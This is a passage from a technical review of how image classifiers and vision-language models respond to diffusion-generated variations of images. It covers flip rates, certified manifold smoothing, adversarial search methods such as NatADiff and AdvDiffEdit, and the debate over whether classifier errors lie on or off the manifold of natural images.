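| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 67.8% | Nie and colleagues |
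| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 67.2% | Liu and Wei |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 0.79 | 73.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.66 and 0.20 | 69.5% | Lin and colleagues |

On unmodified images, the networks Liu and Wei used score 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on ImageNet. On the smaller sets of images they put through the diffusion model, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 67.2% for ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is less certain because it is based on only 200 photographs. The Divide-and-Conquer figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 63.6% to 74.9%, which includes the 74.5% its developers had published.

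These accuracies limit the flip rate. A flip requires the classifier to miss the original's label on at least one of the two images, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. It also cannot be lower than the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the flip rate was therefore between 8.8% and 5.2 + 14.0 = 19.2%. On ImageNet, the range is 7.3% to 58.3%, which is too wide to be useful. Exact flip rates could be calculated from the individual predictions.

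The drop in accuracy has a limit of its own. The classifier gives a variation the original's label whenever it is right about the variation and the label has not changed, so accuracy after the pass is at least 1 − ε′ − δ. Subtracting this from the original accuracy, 1 − ε, gives

drop in accuracy ≤ δ + (ε′ − ε)

With an exact generator, the last part is zero and only label changes can lower the accuracy. Some right answers still become wrong, but just as many wrong answers become right. So the 8.8-point drop on CIFAR-10 means that either at least 8.8% of the variations had a new label or the generator was not exact.

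In the published explanations, accuracy falls because the images' labels change. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images falls steadily as the noise level rises, and attribute this to the loss of the content that determines the label. Liu and Wei found the same decline and write that more images turn into members of other classes. Neither paper reports labels from people, so the share of real label changes is unknown.

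Some evidence suggests that label changes play a role. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at t/T = 0.1 rose from 89.0% to 90.8%. A change in this direction is expected from the toy dataset, where at α = 0.9 a deterministic process changes the label of 10.2% of the points, compared with 14.4% for a random one.

Other evidence suggests that the generator also matters. For the same type of classifier and the same noise level on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% in one study and 86.0% in the other. Liu and Wei used an older diffusion model, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and fewer test images. Before any pass, the classifier scored the same on those images as on the full set, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the gap.

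How often the answer changes also depends on the classifier. In *DiffAug* (2024), Sastry, Dumpala and Oore put ImageNet test photographs through DDA, a multi-step noising and denoising method designed to bring unusual images closer to ordinary ones. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 58.1%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with three kinds of altered images, including some that a diffusion model had noised and denoised in a single step, fell only from 75.7% to 66.8%. Any changes to the images' correct labels should lower the accuracy of both networks by about the same amount, so they probably do not explain the nine-point gap after DDA. The standard network may be more sensitive to realistic changes or to traces left by the generator, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

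The vision transformer ViT-B/16, a larger and newer network, also lost accuracy in the same experiment, falling from 83.7% to 67.4%. Sastry and colleagues recovered most of the loss by averaging a network's predictions for the photograph and its DDA version, which brought the standard ResNet-50 to 74.4% and the transformer to 81.7%. Averaging makes a classifier more useful in practice, but a tester who wants to count flips has to record the answer for each variation separately.

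High accuracy after a pass can also be misleading. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a classifier that detects eyeglasses in celebrity portraits scored 93.8% after a pass to t/T = 0.5, even though the signal share at that level is only 0.08 and a pass can replace the person. But most people in such datasets do not wear glasses, so a classifier that always answered "no glasses" would also score well.

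The amount of noise a test can use depends on what decides the label. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023) trained a diffusion model on about 30,000 microscope images of lymph nodes. An image counts as cancerous if even one pixel in its central 32 × 32 region shows cancer. They used a noise level of t/T = 0.04, at which α is about 0.98. When they added this noise to 1,000 clean test images and removed it with the diffusion model, accuracy stayed close to the original 87%. Adding the noise without removing it reduced accuracy to 66% (guessing would give 50%).

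This comparison shows that a low-noise pass can disturb a classifier much less than the pixel noise it starts from. But Ankile and colleagues also marked places where the pass had destroyed details of the tissue. Because the label can depend on one pixel, losing a detail may change the correct label, and only a specialist could recognise that change.

### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so a test can use almost any question instead of a fixed list of classes. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on pictures of web shop pages. Each page showed five products with photographs from ImageNet, and the model had to pick the one it was asked for. They ran a pixel-space diffusion model over each page in overlapping tiles to avoid shrinking the page.

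The model chose correctly on 93.0% of 200 unaltered pages. Accuracy was 91.5% after a pass to t/T = 0.048, 90.5% at 0.175 and 89.0% at 0.2. The 4.0-point drop at 0.2 has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5 points. Accuracy fell to 81.5% when Lin and colleagues set Divide-and-Conquer to use its higher level, 0.4, on the whole page. These scores combine the answers to several variations of each page, so accuracy on single variations may be lower.

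Combining answers made a large difference in a second task, TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. With Divide-and-Conquer at its usual noise levels, the average score on four separate variations was 10.8 points lower than on the originals, but a majority vote over 20 variations was only 4.0 points lower. The model's answers to different variations of one photograph therefore often disagreed. Voting hid much of this disagreement, so the 10.8-point drop is the relevant figure for a test of random variations.

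Resizing an image before a diffusion pass can do more harm than the pass itself. When Lin and colleagues first shrank the TextVQA photographs to 256 × 256 pixels, as the official version of Divide-and-Conquer does, the loss after a vote over eight variations was 35.7 points. Small writing becomes unreadable at that size. A tester who has to resize an image should include the resized image without added noise among the controls, as with the autoencoder of a latent model.

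In both tasks, almost all the loss came from the part of the image that contained the answer. A pass over only the tiles with writing lowered accuracy about as much as a pass over all the tiles, while a pass over the tiles without writing raised the score by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. If a person can no longer read the writing either, the correct answer has effectively changed, so people should check whether it is still legible. The diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet photographs, not web pages or signs, so there is no reason to expect ε′ = ε here.

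An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost about 26 points on TextVQA with the same method at full size. The two models did not see identical variations, because Divide-and-Conquer uses the tested model to decide where to add more noise. Still, the gap between 26 and 4 points suggests that stability on random variations differs a great deal between vision-language models. Both models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so these figures do not show how stable those are.

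### Flip rates of concept-bottleneck models

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures flip rates directly, though it makes its variations without a diffusion model. The study tested concept-bottleneck models, which first detect attributes that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a label. It compared one such model with an ordinary classifier built on the same network, ResNet-50.

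All the images came from GANs. To make a variation, Zhang and colleagues either added a small random change to the GAN's code for an image or switched some of the image's attributes on or off. They used only images on which the two classifiers agreed. The table gives the flip rates for CUB-200-2011, a dataset with 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes. The size of a code change is its L2 norm.

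| Change | Birds, ordinary | Birds, concept | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Code, size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Code, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 attribute | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 attributes | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 attributes | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

The flip rate depends far more on the dataset than on the classifier, and it is much higher when the classes are hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues added five new classes to RIVAL-10. The ordinary classifier's flip rate under code changes rose to between 3.7% and 12.8% when the new classes resembled the old ones, but stayed at about 1% or less when they did not.

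The flip rate counts every changed answer, even when the bird in the picture now belongs to another species, so the high rates for birds do not show that the classifiers are faulty. Switching attributes is especially likely to change the species, since wing colour may be what distinguishes one species from another. Without labels from people, δ could account for a large part of the flips.

The evidence that concept-bottleneck models flip more often is also weak. After a correction for testing nine settings, only the difference for five attributes on the bird images remained statistically significant. Even that result may be less certain than it appears, because the statistical test assumes that its five sets of 200 images are independent, and they could overlap. Which type of model flipped more often also depended on the underlying network. On RIVAL-10 with ten extra similar classes, the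 concept version flipped less often than the ordinary classifier when both used ResNet-50, but more often when both used DenseNet-161.

Zhang and colleagues caution that results may differ for real images that their generators cannot produce. Their method lets them control precisely which attributes change, which a forward-backward pass does not. However, a forward-backward pass can start from any photograph, including one that the classifier will be given in use.

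### Guarantees for variations along the manifold

A flip rate is an average over random draws, so a classifier with a rate of 0.1% may still fail on some nearby variation. By contrast, the randomized manifold smoothing of Niazi and colleagues guarantees the same answer throughout a region around the image. It draws its noise from the differences between an image's nearest neighbours instead of using a diffusion model.

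The guarantee applies to a majority vote, not to the classifier's answer on a single image. The procedure runs the classifier on 30 noisy copies of the image to find the leading answer, then on 100 new copies to estimate how often that answer occurs. From the second count it calculates a lower limit p for the true share, with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change within a radius of

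r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise setting, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The radius r is measured in standard deviations of the neighbours, so if their standard deviation in some direction is s, the region extends r·s in that direction. The region is therefore an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where natural images differ most.

If all 100 copies receive the same answer, the lower limit is p = 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933, which gives r = 1.5σ. At σ = 0.5, the guarantee covers changes of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation among the neighbours. With 1,000 copies in full agreement, the radius would grow to about 2.46σ.

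The smile detector gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 92% of test faces at σ = 0.02 and 86% at σ = 1. With equal noise in every pixel direction, the share was 93% at σ = 0.02 but 45% at σ = 1, where the detector answered "no smile" for every face. Each figure comes from 100 faces, so a result of 92% has a 95% interval from about 85% to 96%.

A stable answer is desirable only if the correct label stays the same, and the guarantee does not ensure that it does. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise altered smiles and opened or closed mouths, which are features a smile detector should respond to. If the guaranteed region around a face contains both smiling and unsmiling versions of it, the vote must be wrong for some of them. Testers can look for this problem by asking people to label images from the region, as they would with variations from a diffusion model.

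The method also needs neighbours with similar pixels. This works for portraits in which the eyes and mouth are always in the same place, but Niazi and colleagues note that it works less well for raw natural images, because an object may appear anywhere in the frame. A forward-backward pass does not need such neighbours, though it provides no comparable guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues calculated similar guarantees for their GAN images, and these also depended mostly on the dataset. For RIVAL-10, when each attribute was switched at random with a probability of 20%, the vote was guaranteed to stay the same after a change to about three of the 18 attributes on average. For the bird images, the average was below 0.01 attributes, so for almost every image the guarantee did not cover even one changed attribute.

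## What does a deliberate search for misleading variations find?

A test on random variations measures how often a classifier changes its answer, but it will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million draws. A deliberate search can find such failures because it uses the classifier's output to choose which variation to try next.

### From the average case to the worst case

A deliberate search looks for the worst case, rather than the average case that the flip rate describes. The tester first fixes a set S of allowed variations, then looks for at least one that changes the classifier's answer but not the person's.

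A deliberate search can find failures that random variations rarely reach, as a calculation on a flat manifold shows. Suppose the manifold has 20 directions, and a random variation moves the image along each by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. The typical length of the whole move is s√20, or about 4.5s. Suppose also that the classifier fails only if the image moves at least 4.5s in one particular direction. A random variation does this about four times in a million, so a tester would need about 770,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding the failure, which would take nine days at one second each. A search that puts the whole move into that direction reaches the failure with a variation no larger than a typical random one.

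A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel directions, so by the same reasoning the failure under pixel noise lies at 55s, a distance that random noise almost never covers in a single direction. If the image manifold has only about 20 dimensions, searching should therefore improve on random draws much less there than in pixel space.

A search's result depends on S, the set of allowed changes. Expanding S keeps every failure already in it and may add more, so the success rates of two searches are comparable only if both allow the same changes. As with pixel-noise attacks, a failed search does little to show that S contains no misleading variations.

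### Sampling natural images that mislead the classifier

Kang and colleagues describe a way to combine realism with a second goal. With P(x) again the density of natural images, let H(x), called the energy, be a number that is low for the images the tester wants. The aim is to draw images from

P_H(x) ∝ P(x)·exp(−H(x))

The factor P(x) rules out images that do not look natural, and exp(−H(x)) favours those with low energy. To look for wrong answers, a tester could set H(x) = λ·p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the original label y, and λ sets how strongly the search favours errors.

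The tester starts from an image x, makes a variation x′ with a forward-backward pass, and runs the classifier on both. The variation replaces x with probability

min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH = H(x′) − H(x)

Otherwise the tester keeps x and makes another variation of it. With λ = 10, a variation that lowers the probability of the original label from 0.95 to 0.85 always replaces x. One that raises it from 0.85 to 0.95 replaces x 37% of the time, which lets the chain escape dead ends.

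The rule is this simple because of detailed balance. The general rule for such chains, known as Metropolis–Hastings, compares how often the step would occur in each direction:

P(x′)·exp(−H(x′))·U(x′ → x) / (P(x)·exp(−H(x))·U(x → x′))

For an exact diffusion model, P(x′)·U(x′ → x) equals P(x)·U(x → x′), so these factors cancel and leave exp(−ΔH). The tester doesn't have to calculate P or U, which would be very difficult for photographs.

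Suppose a classifier on the toy dataset's line is wrong only for points above 3. Random draws from the standard normal distribution land there 0.135% of the time, or about once in 740 draws. With H(x) = −3x, P_H is a normal distribution centred on 3, and half the draws are failures. The tester can still recover the original rate of 0.135% by weighting each draw by exp(H(x)), which corrects for the oversampling of failures. A search that simply pushes towards a wrong answer provides no way to recover this rate.

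The method needs an exact diffusion model and a chain that can reach every natural image. Kang and colleagues studied only H = 0, which accepts every variation, and left the use of a classifier as H to future work. They expect a trade-off between low-noise passes, which can get stuck, and high-noise passes, which are too coarse to fine-tune a picture. Testing variations of one photograph would also require H to penalize distance from that photograph, because a long chain otherwise drifts away from it. A picture that actually shows another class also has low energy, so people would still have to check the labels.

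The methods researchers have tested on classifiers do not use the acceptance rule. They alter an image to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and rely on the diffusion model to keep the image realistic.

### Optimising the latent code

DiffAttack, the method of Chen, Chen and colleagues whose difference image follows the content of the picture, starts from a photograph. It converts the photograph into a noisy latent code from which Stable Diffusion can rebuild it, then adjusts the code using the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. In simplified form, the search minimises

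−J(f(x′), y) + λ·A(x′, x)

J is the classifier's error on the original label y. A penalizes changes to the diffusion model's attention, the internal record of which parts of the picture relate to one another, and so helps preserve the layout. This limit is soft, so the search can still make a large change if it misleads the classifier well enough.

Two later studies used DiffAttack on ImageNet photographs to attack ResNet-50, then tested the same images on a second network, Swin-B. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina) reports a success rate of 96.3% on ResNet-50 and 56.4% on Swin-B. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% and 42.4%. The transfer rate, which is the success rate on a classifier that the search did not use, differs by 14 points between the studies even though the method and both networks are nominally the same.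 A gap of a few points between two methods tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Guiding the denoising steps

Collins and colleagues developed NatADiff, which generates a new picture from pure noise and steers it towards a wrong answer from the classifier. It therefore tests the classifier on natural-looking images in general rather than on variations of one photograph. They want to imitate the errors that classifiers make on real photographs. Many of these errors come from misleading context. For example, a classifier that relies on the sea to recognise sharks may mislabel a shark lying on sand.

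Steering works because the network's noise estimate ε̂ also shows how to make a noisy image more probable. The gradient of the log density of noisy images is −ε̂/√(1−α). Adding −H to the log density therefore adds √(1−α)·∇H to the noise estimate. With H = −s·log p(ỹ|x), where ỹ is the wrong class that the tester wants and s is a strength setting, the new estimate is

ε̂ − s·√(1−α)·∇log p(ỹ|x̂_0)

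This is classifier guidance, which an earlier method, AdvDiff, used to mislead classifiers. Guidance only approximates sampling from P_H because it uses a single blurred estimate of the clean image, x̂_0. An exact version would average exp(−H) over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

Collins and colleagues found that plain guidance often produces almost the same picture as no guidance, plus a faint crafted pattern. The search has then made ordinary pixel noise by a roundabout route. NatADiff makes two changes to avoid this. It averages the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the image, such as rotated and cropped ones, which weakens patterns that work only at one exact position. It also adds a text prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". The full noise estimate is

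ε_0 + ω(1−μ)·(ε_y − ε_0) + μρ·(ε_both − ε_0) − s·√(1−α)·g

Here ε_0 is the estimate without a prompt, ε_y is the estimate with the true class as the prompt, and ε_both is the estimate with both classes. The last term uses g, the averaged classifier gradient scaled to length 1. Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, which gives the true class a weight of 6 and the mixture a weight of 1.5. During part of the process, they also repeatedly add noise to the image and remove it at each step to repair damage from the steering. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds.

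Nine ImageNet classifiers were tested on 2,000 generated images for each setting. When the search used ResNet-50 and targeted a wrong class with a name similar to the true one, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.3% of the images and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 64.3% on average. With a random wrong class, the rates were 96.9% and 51.8%. AutoAttack, which adds pixel noise, misled ResNet-50 every time but raised the average error of the other eight only from 5.7% to 8.2%. Two adversarially trained networks mislabelled about two-thirds of the images with similarly named target classes, so training on pixel noise gave them little protection.

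However, the 5.7% error rate is for photographs, while NatADiff's pictures come from Stable Diffusion. In a small experiment with 50 images per setting, Collins and colleagues reduced the starting strength s until the search misled ResNet-50 only 38% of the time. The other eight classifiers still mislabelled 33% of these images on average. Much of the transfer may therefore come from using generated pictures, or from the prompt with two classes, rather than from steering towards a classifier's weakness. Measuring the error rate on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of the same classes would show how much the search adds.

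The setting μ limits how much of the wrong class enters the picture. When Collins and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.5 with random target classes, the average success rate across the nine classifiers rose from 56.8% to 69.5%. But some pictures then showed objects from both classes, and others showed only the wrong class.

To check the lower setting, they showed 22 people 60 images each and asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. People chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. The study covered 148 easily recognised classes, so it gives little information about closely related dog breeds, the kind of pair that the version with similar target classes tends to choose. They also did not ask whether the images looked natural.

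When the search used random target classes, ViT-H, the strongest classifier in the study, mislabelled 98.5% of the images made to mislead it. Many of these images contained visible artefacts, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge inflate the success rate.

### Searching for disagreement

A search can also compare two classifiers. *DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, uses a diffusion model to generate images on which two ImageNet classifiers disagree as much as possible. For a class y and classifiers f and g, it maximises

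p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

In the notation of Kang and colleagues, this difference is −H. If the two classifiers give different labels and only one label can be correct, at least one classifier is wrong, even if the true class changed during the search. A person still has to decide which classifier made the error. The search also misses mistakes that both classifiers share. Reznik and colleagues ran a similar search with a GAN.

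### Searching with only the classifier's decision

DiffAttack and NatADiff need the classifier's gradient, which a tester of a commercial system usually cannot get. Wang and Cullina developed AdvDiffEdit for this situation. It needs only to know whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong, and it looks for the lowest noise level at which a forward-backward pass can produce a wrong one:

1. Encode the photograph and noise the code to a chosen level, at first t/T = 0.3, with up to 50 different draws of random noise.
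2. For each draw, estimate the clean image in one step, decode it and run the classifier. Stop at the first wrong answer.
3. Change the chosen noise slightly in random directions. Keep a change only if the answer stays wrong and the picture moves closer to the original.
4. Run all the reverse steps and check the finished image. If the classifier is right again, start another pass with less noise. If line 2 found no wrong answer, try again with more.

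The one-step estimate in line 2 saves a lot of time, but the later reverse steps can undo an error found with it. Wang and Cullina expect the estimate to be closer to the finished image at lower noise levels, so they use more noise when searching for an error and less when trying to preserve it. The default search takes about 1,000 classifier runs and 24 seconds per image.

With noise allowed up to t/T = 0.6, the search found variations that misled ResNet-50 for 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The same variations misled MobileNetV2 71.8% of the time, ViT-B 56.4% and Swin-B 50.3%.

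The success rate depends heavily on the noise limit. Without the refinement in line 3, it rose from 5.6% at a limit of 0.3 to 35.5% at 0.4, 75.4% at 0.5 and 97.3% at 0.6. The 5.6% may include few real discoveries, because Wang and Cullina count every image that the classifier mislabels, including those it mislabeled before any change. On a similar set of photographs, Collins and colleagues found that ResNet-50 mislabels 5.3% without any change.

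At the higher limits, random variations might also change the answer often. The search begins with random draws, and 50 draws have a 95% chance of including an error only if at least 5.8% of all draws cause one. A success rate near 97% therefore suggests that wrong answers are fairly common at these noise levels, at least in the one-step estimates. To find out what the search adds, a tester would need to know how often random variations change the answer at the same levels.

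Wang and Cullina did not ask people to label the results. They limited the noise to 0.6 to avoid changing the content too much, but a pass at that level can still replace much of a picture. Some of the 96.8% may therefore be images whose correct label changed.

### Comparing the success rates

The table shows results for searches against ResNet-50. The average for other classifiers covers three networks in Wang and Cullina's study and eight in Collins and colleagues' study.

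| Search | Measured by | Limit on the change | ResNet-50 | Other classifiers | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | Wang and Cullina | Penalty on attention changes | 96.3% | 61.7% | 62.2 | 0.127 |
| DiffAttack | Collins and colleagues | Penalty on attention changes | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | not given |
| AdvDiffEdit | Wang and Cullina | Noise up to 0.6 | 96.8% | 59.5% | 68.2 | 0.144 |
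| NatADiff, similar class | Collins and colleagues | μ = 0.2, no original | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | none |
| NatADiff, random class | Collins and colleagues | μ = 0.2, no original | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | none |

NatADiff's higher rates do not show that it is the better search, because the three methods' limits have no common scale. NatADiff does not start from a photograph, so its images have no LPIPS distance from an original. It can also choose any picture of the true class, while the other two methods must keep most of a given photograph.

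The two studies' FIDs are not comparable because Wang and Cullina measured the distance to the original photographs, while Collins and colleagues measured it to the ImageNet validation set. Small sets of images also tend to have high FIDs. The unaltered photographs in Collins and colleagues' study had an FID of 58.0, worse than the 51.4 of NatADiff's generated pictures.

LPIPS and FID can also rank attacks in opposite orders. In Wang and Cullina's study, Boundary Attack, a pixel-noise search that also uses only the classifier's decision, had a lower LPIPS than AdvDiffEdit (0.052 against 0.144) but a higher FID (126.0 against 68.2). Its images stayed closer to the originals but, as a set, looked less like photographs. They misled other classifiers only 8.2% of the time.

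### Do the results stay on the manifold?

All these searches assume that the diffusion model will keep their images natural. Defences that purify images before classification make the same assumption, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly in that setting. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) argue that the assumption fails once an attacker sends the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps.

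If x′ is the purified version of an input x, the chain rule gives the gradient of the classifier's error J as

∇ₓJ = (∂x′/∂x)ᵀ·∇J(x′)

The first factor contains the derivative of every run of the denoising network, so an attacker who follows this gradient changes the network's behaviour as well as the classifier's input. Kassis and colleagues state this as a theorem in which the attack adjusts the diffusion model's parameters. The stored weights do not change, but the paper's notation treats the network's behaviour on each input as a separate set of parameters, and the attacker selects the input that makes this behaviour most harmful.

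The toy dataset on a line suggests why a real network is vulnerable. An exact model sets the second pixel value back to zero however far an attacker has moved it. A real network is trained only on natural images with random noise, and crafted noise can produce inputs well outside that training data. For a CIFAR-10 image at α = 0.90, changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the noisy image about ten standard deviations of the random noise in the direction of the attack. The random noise is larger in total, but it is spread over 3,072 directions, so it barely masks a change concentrated in one.

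Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with this pixel limit. The classifier labelled all ten purified versions correctly for 89.1% of the images before the attack and 17.2% after it. A majority vote over the ten versions gave the correct label for 39.5% of the attacked images. A second attack made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited to an LPIPS of 0.05 instead of by pixel. Even with voting, it reduced accuracy to zero for all three ImageNet classifiers tested with DiffPure. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% accuracy for two purification methods under this attack on CIFAR-10, although two others remained substantially more robust.

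Other researchers had already questioned whether purifiers remove crafted noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of their protection to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find an effective direction. Tests of small, local variations use low noise levels, which may be especially easy to exploit. *DiffAttack* (2023), which attacks purifiers and is different from Chen and colleagues' method of the same name, found that short noising processes are vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute.

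These results show that an attacker can control what a diffusion model returns, but they do not show that the returned images are unnatural. Robust accuracy would also fall if the attack steered the model towards rare natural images that the classifier gets wrong, so separating the two explanations would require examining the purified images themselves.

Kassis and colleagues did not study searches for realistic variations, but DiffAttack and NatADiff also send the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model, so they can probably exploit that model's errors in the same way. AdvDiffEdit uses no gradients, and its first stage only selects among ordinary random draws. Selection can still make the generator's rare faults more common among the results. If 1% of random variations change the answer because of an artefact and another 1% because of a natural change, artefacts cause half of the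 failures that the search finds. AdvDiffEdit later refines the noise, which may take the result further from an ordinary draw.

The FIDs are weak evidence that the images found by the search are realistic. AdvDiff had an FID of 50.2 when it used similar target classes, better than the 58.0 of real photographs, yet Collins and colleagues describe its images as ordinary pictures with a small crafted perturbation. A set of images can therefore have a good FID even if every image contains a faint pattern.

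Collins and colleagues also compared their images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. In searches against ResNet-50 with random target classes, NatADiff's images were closer to this collection than AdvDiff's (FID 77.3 versus 92.4), which supports the claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors. NatADiff transfers best with similar target classes, but its images were then further from ImageNet-A than with random target classes, and slightly further than AdvDiff's (95.9 versus 92.7).

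Putting the misleading images through another forward-backward pass is a more informative test. The pass should remove most errors caused by a fragile crafted pattern, whereas a misleading object or background should usually survive. Collins and colleagues ran this test with DiffPure on images made against ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images that the classifiers mislabelled before and after the pass, with PGD, a standard pixel-noise attack, for comparison. The AdvDiff row uses similar target classes.

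| Images | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Other eight, before | Other eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| AdvDiff | 99.9% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

The pass itself causes some errors. For PGD, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 22.4%. For DiffAttack, ResNet-50's error rate was 51 percentage points above the average of the other classifiers before the pass, but only 6 points above it afterwards. The pass therefore removed nearly all of the effect specific to ResNet-50, while the effect shared with other classifiers remained. NatADiff with similar target classes kept more of its specific effect, with the gap falling from 35 points to 12.

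A fragile image may still lie on the manifold. A search often stops soon after the classifier's answer changes, so its results may lie just beyond the classifier's boundary, where a random pass can move them back across. On the line, a point 0.05 beyond a boundary at zero crosses back in 36% of passes at α = 0.99, although it never leaves the manifold. A fairer comparison would measure how often the same pass corrects ResNet-50's errors on natural photographs that lie equally close to its boundary.

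## Do classifiers fail on the image manifold or off it?

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier's errors lie only off the manifold of natural images or also on it. Some argue that adversarial examples exist because training constrains a classifier only on natural images. On this view, its answers elsewhere are arbitrary, so crafted noise only has to push an image off the manifold. Others argue that errors also lie on the manifold, close to images the classifier gets right, but that random test images seldom hit them. The answer affects whether testers can infer anything about how a classifier handles realistic variations from its resistance to pixel noise.

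The toy dataset on a line shows that a classifier can fail only on the manifold or only off it. Each point has coordinates (x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 0, and the true classes meet at x₁ = 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ labels every point on the line correctly, but at x₁ = 2, lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.02 changes its answer. A forward-backward pass with an exact model never reveals this weakness, because it always returns points to the line. The classifier that puts the boundary at x₁ = 0.25 ignores x₂, so changing x₂ never changes its answer, but it mislabels 9.9% of the data.

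### Why attacks leave the manifold

Off-manifold errors are usually easier to reach. Let g be the gradient of a classifier's score, which lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel value. A small step of length r along g changes the score by r‖g‖. An attack that must stay on the manifold can use only g_on, the part of g that runs along the manifold, so a step of the same length changes the score by r‖g_on‖.

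Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is equally sensitive in all 3,072 directions and 20 of them run along the manifold. Then ‖g‖/‖g_on‖ = √(3,072/20) ≈ 12.4, so the on-manifold attack has to move the image about 12 times as far for the same effect. Even if the manifold contains many errors, an unrestricted attack will normally find an off-manifold error first.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a recent version of the off-manifold explanation. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random static and changed it until the network became confident. They then measured how many directions the results varied in, using the participation ratio

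(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance in one principal direction. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in so many directions passes close to every image, so a tiny step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust.

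The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the weakness, because the measured dimension partly reflects how easily the network is fooled. An easily fooled network becomes confident after a tiny change to the static, so the final images vary in almost as many directions as the static did.

### Letters with a known manifold

To tell whether an attack moves an image off the manifold, researchers need to know the manifold exactly. Stutz and colleagues therefore built FONTS, a dataset made by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each attacked image, they searched for the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce. The nearest one was almost always the original image, so they concluded that pixel attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

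They also attacked the classifier by changing only the transformations' settings, which keeps every image on the manifold. This produced errors too, though they were much harder to find. Both positions are therefore partly right about this dataset.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error. To check this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The two were closely linked for FONTS and handwritten characters, but less so for small pictures of clothing, where the learned manifold was less accurate. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with test error,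 except in adversarially trained networks.

On-manifold adversarial training also reduced test error, most clearly when there were few training images. Adversarial training on pixel noise, by contrast, needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy.

The result about the direction of pixel attacks is solid for simple characters, but nobody can repeat the exact measurement on photographs because their manifold is unknown. The claim about generalisation needs more qualification, because test error is an average and attacks are designed to find the worst case. In FONTS the gap between average and worst-case error may be small, since a letter in a given font has only six transformation settings.

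*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also uses artificial images from a known process, and recalculates the correct label after each attack. The on-manifold errors looked ambiguous to people. When the network was trained with Gaussian pixel noise, its errors under pixel attacks also resembled ordinary test errors. On-manifold failures may therefore often be borderline cases, which are weaker evidence against a classifier than errors on clear images.

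### Rare errors close to almost every point

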